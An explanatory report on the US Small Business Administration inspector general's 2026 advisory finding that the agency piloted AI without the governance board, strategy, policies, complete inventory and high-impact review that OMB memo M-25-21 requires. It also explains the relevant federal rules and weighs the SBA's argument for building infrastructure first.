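# The SBA Inspector General's 2026 Advisory on AI Governance

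## What did the inspector general say, and who oversees the SBA?

On September 28, 2026, the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration (SBA) published a management advisory on the agency's use of artificial intelligence. The SBA backs loans to small businesses, and its inspector general is an independent watchdog within the agency. The inspector general found that the SBA was piloting several AI models without the governance that federal rules require, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026), an article on the federal technology news site FedScoop. The agency had not finished an AI strategy, written a policy on generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, audio, video or code) or convened its AI governance board. It also had no process for identifying which uses of AI affect people most seriously. The inspector general made six recommendations,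 and the SBA agreed with all of them.

The advisory, Report 26-15, became public on September 28, though some notices of it carry a later date. Targeted News Service, a Washington wire service, listed the same document under the same report number on October 21. Its title for the report begins "SBA's Process", while the name of the file on the SBA's website has "Progress" instead.

### What the SBA does

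The SBA is small for a federal agency. Its annual budget is usually about $1 billion, according to *SBA's Office of Inspector General and Its Relationship with Congress* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. The budget understates the agency's reach, because much of its work is deciding who qualifies for credit. In its main program, known as 7(a), a bank or other lender makes a loan to a small business, and the SBA promises to cover part of the loss if the borrower does not repay. The SBA's guaranteed loans totaled about $163 billion as of June 2025, according to the inspector general's figures in Coleman's *SBA Hot Topic Tuesday*, a column on small-business lending.

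A faulty eligibility check at the SBA can affect tens of thousands of loans. Between August 2023 and December 2024, the SBA approved and paid out 73,302 loans under 7(a), worth about $32 billion, or roughly $440,000 each. In that period the SBA, rather than the lender, determined whether applicants were eligible, using its Risk Mitigation Framework. The inspector general's office (SBA OIG) reported in *SBA's Screening of 7(a) Loan Applications Under its Risk Mitigation Framework* (2026) that the framework did not screen, or did not fully screen, for three of the six eligibility requirements. SBA OIG (2026) told Congress in its report for the six months to March 2026 that one of the gaps was in checking whether the business was in a foreign country. The SBA gave the job of determining eligibility back to lenders on June 1, 2025.

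The SBA also lends directly after disasters, to households as well as firms. For these borrowers speed matters nearly as much as the decision itself, which is why, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, the inspector general looked at staffing, the volume of applications and how quickly the agency approved loans, according to the SBA's own list of publications. In fiscal year 2025 Congress added $2.249 billion to the disaster loan account. (The federal fiscal year runs from October through September.)

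Congress chose the SBA to run two of its largest pandemic relief programs for business, the Paycheck Protection Program and the COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loans. The agency's appropriation rose from $715 million in fiscal year 2019 to $762 billion in fiscal year 2020, and its staff roughly doubled by 2021. The Congressional Research Service notes that pandemic loans will stay on the SBA's books for up to 30 years and that prosecutors have until at least 2032 to bring fraud cases. One of the agency's AI pilots looks for fraud in these loans.

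Borrowers flagged by such a search can be suspended. By July 2026 the SBA had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers whom it tied to $10 billion in suspected pandemic fraud, as Smith reported in *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (2026). That is about $67,000 a borrower, which suggests that many of them are very small businesses. A suspended borrower generally cannot get a new SBA loan or federal contract while the investigation or litigation lasts. Some of the 150,000 will have committed fraud, but the number of suspensions alone does not show how many innocent borrowers, if any, have lost access to federal credit in the meantime.

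The agency's fourth line of work is federal contracting. The SBA decides which firms may enter programs that help them compete for government contracts, such as the 8(a) Business Development Program for disadvantaged owners. It can shut firms out of these programs too. In December 2025 it asked every 8(a) participant for financial records, and in January 2026 it suspended over 1,000 of them.

### What an inspector general can and cannot do

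Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after a Senate committee concluded that federal agencies, with rare exceptions, had not adequately policed their own programs. More than 70 federal bodies now have an inspector general. The Act gives the SBA's inspector general three main purposes: to audit and investigate the agency's programs, to recommend policies that would make them more efficient and less open to fraud, and to keep both the SBA's administrator and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems and progress in fixing them.

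The inspector general works inside the SBA and reports to its administrator, under the administrator's "general supervision". But the administrator cannot fire the inspector general, choose what the office examines, or stop an audit, investigation or subpoena. SBA staff must hand over the records the inspector general asks for. The office hires its own people and has its own line in the federal budget, $37.02 million in fiscal year 2026. If the inspector general believes the President's budget request would substantially inhibit the office's work, the President must pass the inspector general's comments on to Congress.

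These safeguards protect the inspector general from the SBA much better than from the White House. The President can remove an inspector general, and in January 2025 President Trump removed several, including Hannibal "Mike" Ware, who had led the SBA's office since 2018. The current inspector general, William W. Kirk, did not take office until January 6, 2026. The office has also shrunk, from the equivalent of 211 full-time staff in fiscal year 2024 to 182 in 2025, and it has requested 154 for 2027.

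The inspector general's criticism is hard to attribute to a dispute between two administrations. Trump appointed both Kirk and the SBA's administrator, Kelly Loeffler, and the AI rules that the SBA had not met date from April 2025, when he was already back in office.

The inspector general can only make recommendations on policy, and nothing in the Act lets the office order the SBA to convene a board, publish a strategy or switch off a pilot. Its investigators have police powers, and their cases led to 234 indictments and similar charges and 221 convictions in fiscal year 2025, but failing to finish an AI strategy is not a crime. The office can still influence the SBA through its access to the agency, publicity and direct reporting to Congress. It reports to Congress twice a year and publishes an annual list of the most serious management challenges facing the SBA. In the December 2025 list,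 published nine months before the advisory, the office had already warned that the agency's technology leaders must "consistently identify and classify" any uses of AI.

### What kind of document the advisory is

A management advisory is usually less intensive than a hands-on test of an agency's AI tools, though the phrase "the inspector general found" can suggest that auditors ran such a test at the SBA. The difference affects how much readers can rely on the advisory's findings.

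An inspector general's most formal product is the audit. Auditors follow government-wide standards known as the Yellow Book, which the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) issues. Other reviews generally follow separate standards from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, the umbrella body for inspectors general. These reviews include evaluations, which assess whether a program does what it should, often by examining actual decisions. *SBA's 7(a) Loan Guaranty Purchase Denial Review Process*, for example, examined cases in which reviewers had recommended that the agency refuse or reduce a payout on a guarantee, and found that the SBA's final decisions were not always appropriate.

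An evaluation can be a large project. Every year, for example, the inspector general hires an outside accounting firm to examine the SBA's information security. SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) describes auditors testing the agency's controls against federal guidance. The accounting firm KPMG did the following year's evaluation. Bracken's *After gap in cyber risk tracking, SBA tells OIG it has replacement tool* (2026) reports that it covered the nine months from October 1, 2025 through June 30, 2026. KPMG rated individual parts of the security program and gave incident response top marks.

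A management advisory reports a problem to the managers who can fix it. It is related to the advisory memorandum, which SBA OIG's *Overview of the OIG*, an archived web page, describes as a memorandum sent to program officials after an investigation found a serious systemic deficiency, with suggestions for what to change. Today's advisories need not start from a criminal case. For the AI advisory, the inspector general's staff compared the SBA's arrangements with the federal requirements and spoke to the agency's managers.

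This method is enough for most of what the advisory covers, such as whether a board has met. The SBA's deputy chief information officer, Douglas Robertson, acknowledged in a reply that the agency had not completed every federal requirement. The method provides much weaker evidence about the AI tools themselves. The inspector general's central warning, as Bracken quotes it, is that the SBA "could deploy or rely on AI tools without sufficient oversight". This describes a risk and is not a finding that any tool has wrongly flagged a borrower or leaked a file.

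### The other overseers

Three other bodies have a say in how the SBA uses AI, and press coverage tends to run them together with the inspector general.

The standards in the inspector general's advisory come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells federal agencies how to manage themselves. Its memorandum M-25-21, dated April 3, 2025, sets the current requirements for agencies' own use of AI. OMB is part of the executive branch, like the SBA, and unlike an inspector general, it can issue instructions that agencies have to follow. It also reviews their budget requests, which gives them another reason to comply.

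GAO audits federal agencies for Congress and sits outside the executive branch, so the SBA's administrator has no supervisory authority over it. GAO can compare many agencies, while an inspector general knows one agency closely. The Congressional Research Service's *SBA's Office of Inspector General* (2022) describes the two kinds of work as complementary. The two offices coordinate to avoid duplicate audits, but their subjects still overlap. GAO published its own criticism of the SBA's AI reporting in May 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on small business contracting and innovation research. In November it released another report on the SBA's improper payments, which are payment errors. Like the inspector general, GAO can recommend changes but cannot require them.

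Unlike the auditors, Congress can require the SBA to act. The House Committee on Small Business and the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship oversee the SBA, call its officials to testify and draft the laws that govern it. Kirk appeared before the Senate committee in February 2026 to talk about fraud. In May the House committee unanimously approved a bill that would make the SBA report to Congress every year on its use of AI, as FedScoop reported. Another bill, the *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, would direct the SBA's administrator to take whatever actions are necessary to implement GAO's recommendations on AI, which the SBA is now free to decline.

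### What "resolved" and "closed" mean

Bracken reports that the SBA "agreed with and resolved" all six recommendations. In federal auditing, "resolved" does not mean fixed, and the agency had not fixed the six problems.

A recommendation is resolved when the agency and the inspector general agree on what the agency will do about it, and closed when the agency has shown that it did so. To close one, managers must supply "sufficient evidence that corrective actions have been taken", according to the inspector general's list of recommendations still open at the end of 2024 (SBA OIG, 2025). A recommendation that the agency has carried out only in part stays open, for example when the agency has remedied some of the costs in question but not all. The SBA's agreement to finish the AI governance board's charter and bring its members together was enough to resolve the recommendation about the board.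 To close it, the agency will have to produce evidence, such as a finished charter and some record that the officials have met.

When the advisory came out, all six recommendations were resolved, but the inspector general was still waiting for the evidence needed to close them. The office sometimes checks on recommendations even after closing them, in what it calls a verification inspection. One such inspection, *SBA's Desktop Loss Verification Process*, examined whether the SBA had made the corrections recommended in audit 19-23, which covered how the agency verifies disaster losses without a site visit.

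## What must a federal agency do when it uses AI?

The inspector general measured the SBA against rules that Congress and two presidents set between 2020 and 2025. To describe federal agencies' AI requirements, GAO reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. The four documents that matter most for the SBA are a 2020 executive order, a 2022 law, and two OMB memoranda, M-24-10 and its replacement, M-25-21.

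### From the first inventories to M-24-10

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in the federal government, on December 3, 2020. It set out principles for agencies' use of AI and required agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases. A use case is a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI. Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same year. That law required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, and it is the basis for the compliance plans that agencies must now publish.

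Congress then wrote the inventory into law through the Advancing American AI Act, which took effect on December 23, 2022, as part of the annual defense bill. The first purpose the U.S. Code lists for the Act is to encourage agencies' AI programs, so Congress did not intend the Act only to restrict them. Under the section headed *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, the director of OMB must require every agency head to keep an inventory. It must cover both current and planned uses, and agencies must share their inventories with each other where practicable.

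According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, the May 2026 report that criticized the SBA's AI reporting, the Act requires inventories only through 2027, while OMB's guidance has no end date. If Congress does not renew the requirement, agencies will still have to produce an inventory in 2028, but only under OMB's guidance, which the executive branch could withdraw without Congress's approval.

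Under President Biden, OMB went well beyond inventories with M-24-10, a memo issued on March 28, 2024. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), a comparison for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the memo required extra safeguards for two kinds of AI. "Rights-impacting" AI was a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, privacy, housing or credit. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. Agencies had to assess and test both kinds and monitor them in use. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to check for discrimination, notify the people affected and offer a way to opt out.

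### What M-25-21 kept and what it changed

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI at the start of his second term. This did not undo what agencies had already done under the order, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which began a review of the inherited policies and, FedScoop reported, ordered revisions to OMB's guidance on AI. In response, OMB issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on April 3, 2025, and used it to rescind M-24-10.

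OMB now wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. It told them to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach", remove unnecessary requirements and treat governance as a way to enable adoption. In the announcement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". OMB applied the same thinking to its own requirements. For example, an agency does not have to create a new AI governance board if an existing body can do the work.

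M-25-21 kept many of the earlier requirements. Agencies still have Chief AI Officers, publish AI inventories, and test and assess their riskier AI before using it. As before, a Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard but must track the waivers and report them to OMB. M-25-21 merged the two earlier risk categories into one, "high-impact AI", which covers AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on matters such as rights, safety or access to credit.

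People affected by a decision lost more than agencies did. According to Langevin's comparison, OMB dropped the requirement for public notice in plain language and the right to opt out, but kept a right to remedies or appeals. Anyone in the agency who did not help develop a risky system can now do its independent review, which previously had to come from the Chief AI Officer or an advisory board. OMB also added an exemption for small, short pilots that the Chief AI Officer has certified.

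Brookings stresses the continuity between the memos. Langevin worries more about the discretion that M-25-21 gives to agencies, since small ones may struggle to build their own procedures as well-funded ones can. I think these readings are compatible. The memos set similar duties, but whether an agency meets them now depends more on its own staff and money.

### Which duties apply to the SBA

M-25-21 covers almost the whole executive branch, including independent regulators that Executive Order 13960 had left out. It applies to AI that an agency develops, uses or acquires, and to AI that a contractor or anyone else develops or runs on the agency's behalf. Even a very simple system can count as AI, but software that only follows rules written by people does not, and neither does a common commercial product with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor. National security systems come under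 separate policies.

Some of the duties apply only to "CFO Act agencies", which the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 requires to have a chief financial officer. Federal law lists 24 of them, including the SBA, at section 901(b) of title 31 of the U.S. Code.

Two of the duties in the inspector general's advisory apply to the SBA only because it is a CFO Act agency. It must convene an AI governance board of senior officials and publish an AI strategy. CFO Act agencies must also appoint a Chief AI Officer at the level of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, or equivalent. Other agencies can appoint someone several ranks lower. Langevin writes that every federal agency must publish a strategy. That misreads the memo, but the SBA must publish one either way.

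OMB set most of the deadlines in days from April 3, 2025, which gives these dates:

| Duty | Who it applies to | Time allowed | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Chief AI Officer | Every agency | 60 days | June 2, 2025 |
| Convene an AI governance board | CFO Act agencies | 90 days | July 2, 2025 |
| Publish an AI strategy | CFO Act agencies | 180 days | September 30, 2025 |
| Publish a compliance plan and send it to OMB | Every agency | 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | September 30, 2025 |
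| Update internal policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy | Every agency | 270 days | December 29, 2025 |
| Develop a generative AI policy | Every agency ("should") | 270 days | December 29, 2025 |
| Put the minimum practices for high-impact AI in place and document them | Every agency except intelligence agencies | 365 days | April 3, 2026 |
| Publish an inventory of AI use cases | Every agency except the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Yearly | Set by OMB; January 2026 for the 2025 inventories |

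Every fixed deadline had passed by the time the advisory came out on September 28, 2026. The SBA's governance board was almost 15 months overdue, and its strategy was almost exactly a year overdue.

Some of these duties are easy to meet. An agency can name an existing official as Chief AI Officer if that person has significant expertise in AI. At the SBA, Chief Information Officer Hartley Caldwell holds both jobs, according to FedScoop. An agency that neither uses AI nor expects to can publish a statement saying so instead of a compliance plan. The SBA could not do this because it had several AI pilots under way.

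### "Must" and "should"

OMB wrote in its memo that each CFO Act agency "must" develop an AI strategy, but that agencies "should" develop a generative AI policy. The memo distinguishes requirements from recommendations, so on a strict reading, the SBA violated a requirement by not finishing its strategy, but only failed to follow a recommendation by not writing a generative AI policy. Bracken includes both among "federally required governance components", which is a little too strong for the policy.

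Even under the strict reading, the SBA still has some obligation. OMB listed the generative AI policy in the memo's closing table of actions, with the same 270-day limit as the mandatory policy updates. It also wrote that agencies "must establish clear expectations for their workforce on appropriate AI use". An agency could do that without a separate document on generative AI, but a policy on acceptable use is the obvious way. The inspector general's recommendation therefore makes sense even if the policy is optional.

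### How OMB can enforce the memo

M-25-21 sets no fine or other penalty for an agency that misses a deadline. It mostly gives OMB information. Agencies must send OMB their inventories and compliance plans, and must report within 30 days if the post of Chief AI Officer changes hands or falls vacant, or if they grant or revoke a waiver. OMB can ask to see an agency's reasons for deciding that a use of AI is not high-impact after all, and can check on the minimum practices through periodic accountability reviews. It can follow up on what it learns, and its say over budgets gives it some leverage.

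The memo's toughest provision requires an agency to safely stop any high-impact use of AI that does not comply with the minimum practices, unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applies. The agency itself first decides whether a use is high-impact. If its officials decide that it is not, the provision does not apply, though the agency's Chief AI Officer can revisit that decision at any time. No comparable rule applies to an agency that lacks a board or strategy, so an agency with neither can keep running its pilots.

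Agencies have complied poorly with several sets of AI rules. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under key federal AI authorities. Nearly half of agencies had not published AI inventories even though they evidently used machine learning. Some agencies may have done required work without leaving public evidence of it, but that is unlikely to explain a missing public inventory. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, more than five years after Executive Order 13960.

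OMB wrote in a footnote that M-25-21 gives the public no rights and places no obligations on them. If an AI tool wrongly flags a borrower for fraud and the use is high-impact, the agency must ensure that the borrower has access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". But a borrower who gets neither has no legal right to them under the memo, and would have to turn to other laws or the agency's ordinary appeals process.

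### What is in force in December 2026

M-25-21 remains in force, and no later OMB memorandum has changed the duties in the table. Newer rules add to M-25-21, and most of them concern how agencies buy AI.

OMB issued M-25-22, a companion memorandum on purchasing, on the same day as M-25-21. According to the law firm Hunton, M-25-22 requires agencies to make sure their contracts let them monitor an AI system's performance and risks. Contracts should also bar vendors from training AI on government data without the agency's explicit consent.

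In December 2025 OMB added requirements for large language models, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out an executive order that Trump signed that July. Agencies must write two principles into new contracts for these models: truthfulness in answering factual questions, and ideological neutrality. They must also get basic documents from the vendor, such as its acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. By March 11, 2026, agencies had to update their purchasing policies and include a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. None of the inspector general's six recommendations to the SBA specifically addresses these contract terms.

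OMB issues the instructions for the inventory and revises them. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) is based on the 2020 executive order, the 2022 Act and M-25-21. According to GAO, it requires agencies to report pilots and uses they have retired within the past year, as well as AI in full operation. OMB had published its instructions online in earlier years, but it did not do so for the 2025 inventories, and FedScoop had to obtain them independently. That made it harder for outsiders to tell what agencies had to report and when.

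In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, said in guidance on federal hiring that AI tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably do not fall into the category that needs stricter risk management, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026). M-25-21 presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for a decision, so whether a screening tool is presumed high-impact depends largely on how an agency reads "principal basis".

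The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains when material that agencies produce with AI becomes a federal record they must keep, but it expressly leaves AI governance to other policies. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, set AI-specific acquisition rules effective October 19, 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Those rules came three weeks after the advisory and did not affect its findings.

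## Which parts of AI governance did the inspector general find missing?

The inspector general's six recommendations closely follow M-25-21. OMB had asked for all six items by September 28, 2026, and the SBA had not fully delivered any of them, although Bracken reports that the inspector general credited the agency with "initial steps". The table shows the number of days between OMB's deadlines and the advisory's release.

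| Recommendation | What the SBA had done | Days late |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the AI governance board's charter and bring officials together | Left the charter unfinished and not convened the board | 453 |
| Finalize and publish the AI strategy and compliance plan | Not finalized the strategy | 363 |
| Create a process to review and update policies on IT, data, privacy and cybersecurity | Begun updating its AI-related policies, according to what officials told GAO in April 2026 | 273 |
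| Adopt a generative AI policy with safeguards | Not developed one | 273 |
| Collect all AI use cases across the agency and update the inventory at least yearly | Published a first inventory in March 2026, which omitted a fraud-detection pilot | Next yearly update not yet due |
| Create a process to identify high-impact uses | Not created one | 178 |

The 178 days are counted from April 3, 2026, the deadline for agencies to have safeguards in place for high-impact AI, because OMB set no separate deadline for the high-impact process. Agencies had to identify their high-impact uses before they could put those safeguards in place.

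The day counts are a poor guide to how much each gap matters. An agency can run a tool carefully without a published strategy, but the two gaps at the bottom of the table put borrowers at greater risk. The minimum practices cover only high-impact uses, and officials cannot classify a use that nobody has told them about.

### The board

OMB requires an official at the level of deputy secretary or equivalent to chair the AI governance board. At the SBA, that would be the deputy administrator. The Chief AI Officer is vice-chair. The board must include the officials responsible for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, legal counsel, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Officials from other fields, such as procurement, human resources and the program offices that use AI, must join when their work is relevant. The board should consult outside experts as needed.

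The mix of members matters because IT staff cannot answer every question about an AI tool. If a tool searches old loans for signs of fraud, for example, IT staff can judge whether it runs securely. But a lawyer is better placed to say whether a flag is enough to suspend a borrower, and a civil rights official is more likely to ask whether the tool flags some groups' businesses more often than others.

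The SBA particularly needs a senior board chair from outside its technology office. Caldwell is both Chief Information Officer and Chief AI Officer, so he runs the agency's technology and is also the main official overseeing its use of AI. The board would bring in a more senior official who could overrule the technology office or settle a dispute between it and a loan program.

Convening a board should not have been very hard. Some SBA officials already cover several of the required fields. For example, Anna Maria Calcagno is both chief data officer and statistical official, according to the SBA's website. OMB's memo requires agencies to convene the officials but does not mention a charter, so the SBA could have held a first meeting while still drafting one.

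The SBA could also have given the job to an existing body. Its Business Technology Investment Council already oversees IT investments, and its Data Governance Board has existed since January 2020. Either would probably have needed changes. For instance, the Chief Information Officer and the Chief Financial Officer co-chair the council, but OMB wants a chair at deputy level. Still, 15 months was ample time to add members and a new chair to a working committee.

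### The strategy and the compliance plan

OMB designed the AI strategy mainly to help agencies adopt AI. Each strategy must describe the current and planned uses that matter most to the agency's mission. It must also assess the agency's "AI maturity", which OMB defines as its capacity to adopt AI successfully and responsibly, manage the risks and comply with federal rules. The agency then has to explain how it will become more mature, covering at least seven subjects:

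- infrastructure for developing, testing, deploying and monitoring AI
- access to good data, and the ability to trace which data went into a system
- the agency's overall capacity for AI innovation
- tools for AI research and development
- the operations and governance needed to manage risks, including security and privacy
- hiring and training staff, including basic AI literacy for people who do not work on AI
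- identifying and tracking future AI investments and purchases

Agencies must use OMB's template and put the strategy on their websites, in a form that the public can understand.

The SBA has many possible uses of AI to consider in a strategy. Experts GAO convened in 2025 suggested that the agency could use AI to clean up the contracting data it receives from other agencies, help draft its annual reports to Congress, and spot contractors that are running late or over budget. SBA officials agreed that AI could shorten the drafting, which they do by hand, but named cost as a barrier. GAO describes another agency that built an AI tool for market research and then could not afford to maintain it. If the SBA tracked planned investments as part of a strategy, it would be more likely to notice such a problem before paying for a tool.

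The compliance plan has the narrower purpose of telling OMB and the public how an agency will meet the requirements of M-25-21 and make its existing AI principles and guidelines consistent with the memo. If the SBA had published one on time, outsiders could have read the agency's own account of the unfinished work a year before the inspector general described it.

### Policies for ordinary IT and for generative AI

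The recommendation on IT, data, privacy and cybersecurity policies matters because such policies often determine whether an AI tool gets the right data and the right checks. OMB told agencies to revisit these policies and update them "where necessary". The data topics include lawful access and representativeness. GAO notes that a fraud-detection tool may flag legitimate activity if its developers trained it on insufficient or skewed historical data. For example, if the SBA trained a model mostly on loans that investigators already suspected, the model might do badly on ordinary borrowers.

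OMB wants agencies to reconsider how they authorize systems for cybersecurity, and suggests continuous monitoring and continuous authorization. An agency normally tests a system and documents its security before giving it an authorization to operate. A single approval doesn't suit AI well because a vendor's update can change how a model behaves.

The SBA had started on some of this work. In early April 2026, officials told GAO that they were updating the agency's AI-related policies. They called the Open Data Plan, which the SBA had issued in June 2025, a fundamental precursor to finishing the AI policy. The SBA's *U.S. Small Business Administration Data Governance Materials* lists publishing an open data plan among the Data Governance Board's goals for 2022, so the plan was about two and a half years late. OMB did not issue its guidance on open government data until January 2025, which may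 explain much of the delay.

The inspector general asked for a process for reviewing these policies, which is more useful than a single round of updates because OMB replaced its main AI memo barely a year after issuing it, and the technology changes even faster. But OMB's deadline was for the updates themselves, so the SBA will still be out of compliance with M-25-21 if it creates a process and does not use it.

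The AI strategy covers every kind of AI and sets the agency's direction, while the generative AI policy tells employees what they may do with tools such as chatbots. The summary line above Bracken's article merges the two into "a generative AI strategy". The need for a generative AI policy has grown quickly, as GAO found that generative AI use at selected agencies increased about ninefold from 2023 through 2024.

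OMB asked agencies only for terms of acceptable use, along with safeguards and oversight that let staff use generative AI "without posing undue risk", and left the details to each agency. In working out those details, the SBA would probably need to address the risks that GAO's experts described.

One gap concerns which AI tools employees may use, and for what. Cloud services, including those with AI, must go through FedRAMP, a government-wide security program, but a secure chatbot can still be a bad choice for deciding whether a business qualifies for a loan.

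The inspector general also found that the SBA lacked rules on what employees may type into AI tools. The SBA holds tax records, bank details and business plans, and GAO's experts worried about who could see companies' proprietary information once it entered an outside vendor's system. One expert said agencies should tell applicants when AI helps review their material.

The policy would also need to specify who checks the output. Generative AI can produce plausible falsehoods, and one of GAO's experts had seen models put incorrect citations and outdated information into training materials. It would be better to specify what the reviewer has to check as well, such as whether each figure in a summary matches the borrower's file. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, so simply requiring human review may not be enough.

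Without a policy, an SBA loan officer who wants a chatbot to summarize an application has to work out from general privacy and security rules whether that is allowed. Officers may avoid useful tools out of caution or carelessly paste confidential records into them.

### The inventory and the high-impact process

The inspector general asked the SBA to create and follow a process for collecting AI use cases from across the agency. Following the process matters because the SBA published no AI inventory in 2024, even though officials told GAO that they had introduced a central submission form that year to identify AI throughout the agency.

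The inspector general found that the SBA's AI inventory did not include a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The SBA published the inventory on March 12, 2026, and has not updated the page since. Timing may partly explain the omission. The inventory covers 2025, and all seven of its entries have 2025 operational dates, so a pilot that began in 2026 might have missed the cutoff. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists between the yearly rounds but does not require it. However, Congress wanted inventories to include planned uses, and the public has good reason to know about a tool that may mark borrowers as suspected fraudsters.

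The last recommendation concerns how the SBA decides whether a use of AI is high-impact. OMB makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for a process to make and document that decision. The officer must also arrange an independent review before anyone accepts the risk of a high-impact use, and keep a central record of these uses and the decisions about them.

SBA managers told the inspector general that the fraud pilot was not high-impact, although the agency had no process for deciding this. The inspector general disagreed. A process would not guarantee the right answer, but it would require someone to write down the reasons so that others could check them.

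### Did the SBA already have an AI governance body?

In April 2026, SBA officials told GAO that the agency's Data Governance Board and its "AI Governance Council" were piloting small projects to test the security, value and performance of AI. In September, however, the inspector general found that the SBA had not convened its AI governance board. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither GAO nor Bracken explains the difference.

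Both statements can be true if the council is a different body from the board that OMB requires. A group of technical staff could meet to run pilots without a deputy-level chair or anyone from the legal and civil rights offices. The council may instead be the required board under another name, with some members already working on pilots while the charter was unfinished. Or the council may have existed mostly on paper. GAO was repeating what officials had said, and its report does not list the council's members or meeting dates.

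The SBA's website lists two governance boards on which the Chief Information Officer serves, the Business Technology Investment Council and an Architecture Review Board, and neither is an AI body. This is weak evidence that the SBA has no AI council, because the page is partly out of date. It still cites President Biden's revoked executive order as the reason for the AI inventory and calls Douglas Robertson the acting Chief Information Officer. The list could be missing an AI council for the same reason.

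The SBA's response to the advisory is better evidence, because the agency agreed to finish the charter and bring the officials together. If the AI Governance Council had already met OMB's requirements, the agency could have disputed the recommendation. Most likely, some SBA officials were working together on AI, but not as the board that M-25-21 describes. The charter, a list of members and the minutes of any meetings would show whether this is correct.

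The Data Governance Board does not provide the missing oversight either. Its purpose, according to the SBA's *U.S. Small Business Administration Data Governance Board Charter* (2020), is to oversee good data practices throughout the agency. The board's published goals for 2021 to 2023 include improving the data inventory and staff data skills, but none mentions AI. The board could have taken on AI later, as the officials' statement to GAO implies. Even so, officials who both run and oversee pilots may be slow to notice problems with their own projects or reluctant to stop them.

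### The argument for infrastructure first

SBA managers told the inspector general that over the past year they had focused on IT infrastructure, cloud computing and network reliability, which would prepare the agency for more advanced tools. In the SBA's written response, Robertson acknowledged the unfinished requirements and said the agency was "actively working to establish and mature the governance, policy, and risk management structures" for responsible AI. Robertson added that the agency was balancing innovation and operational needs with safety, privacy, security and public trust.

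The inspector general answered that the technology investments were more likely to succeed if the SBA also had "appropriate governance over AI use" and fully complied with the federal requirements.

The SBA has a reasonable case for spending on infrastructure. OMB tells agencies to make sure AI projects have adequate IT, and the SBA's systems needed work. The evaluation summarized in the SBA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* found that the agency had defined security policies but did not consistently carry them out. A governance board cannot make an AI tool safe if the network it runs on is insecure. Staff time was also scarce. In February 2026, after the people responsible for the AI inventory had left, SBA officials told GAO they were still deciding how to fill those roles.

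The infrastructure work does not explain why the board had not met. Its dozen officials could have met and approved a generative AI policy without a better network or a move to the cloud. OMB also wants agencies to plan for infrastructure in their AI strategies. The SBA spent a year improving its systems without a finished plan for the AI they were supposed to support, so it had less basis for knowing what its AI projects would need. The money was not necessarily wasted, because cloud services and a reliable network benefit the whole agency.

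The pilots are a bigger problem for the SBA's argument. An agency that is not ready for AI could sensibly postpone both AI and the rules for it, but the SBA started seven pilots or pre-pilots in June, September and December 2025. OMB's deadline for convening the board was July 2 of that year. Officials told GAO that these projects were at an early stage and did not yet involve end users, which limits the harm they could do. The fraud pilot is harder to treat as just a technical trial, since it could flag real loans as fraudulent.

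An agency that waits for better technology can also end up without the technology or the oversight. A later article by Bracken reports that this happened with the SBA's cybersecurity. The agency had planned to put extra oversight checkpoints and automated reminders into a new system for governance, risk and compliance, due by June 1, 2026. It then dropped the system and tracked cybersecurity risks by hand. The inspector general's office found that this contributed to delays or gaps in monitoring, including in annual security assessments and keeping systems' authorizations valid. The SBA has since chosen a replacement from the software company ServiceNow.

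This episode gives some support to both sides. Better software would probably have helped the SBA keep up with its security checks, as its managers might point out. But the SBA had tied an improvement in oversight to a product it never deployed, and it would run the same risk if it delayed AI governance until its infrastructure was ready.

The inspector general's claim that governance makes technology projects more likely to succeed is plausible, but Bracken's account gives no data to support it, such as a comparison of agencies with and without active boards. GAO offers indirect support, since its experts warned against patchwork uses of AI and advised agencies to work out where it would help most before adopting it, which is much of what a strategy is for. GAO also cites a study by the research organization RAND, based on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers, which found that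 leaders with little technical expertise may set poor objectives for AI projects. That finding supports having a strategy, but it also gives reason to doubt that a board of senior officials will write a good one unless some of them understand AI.

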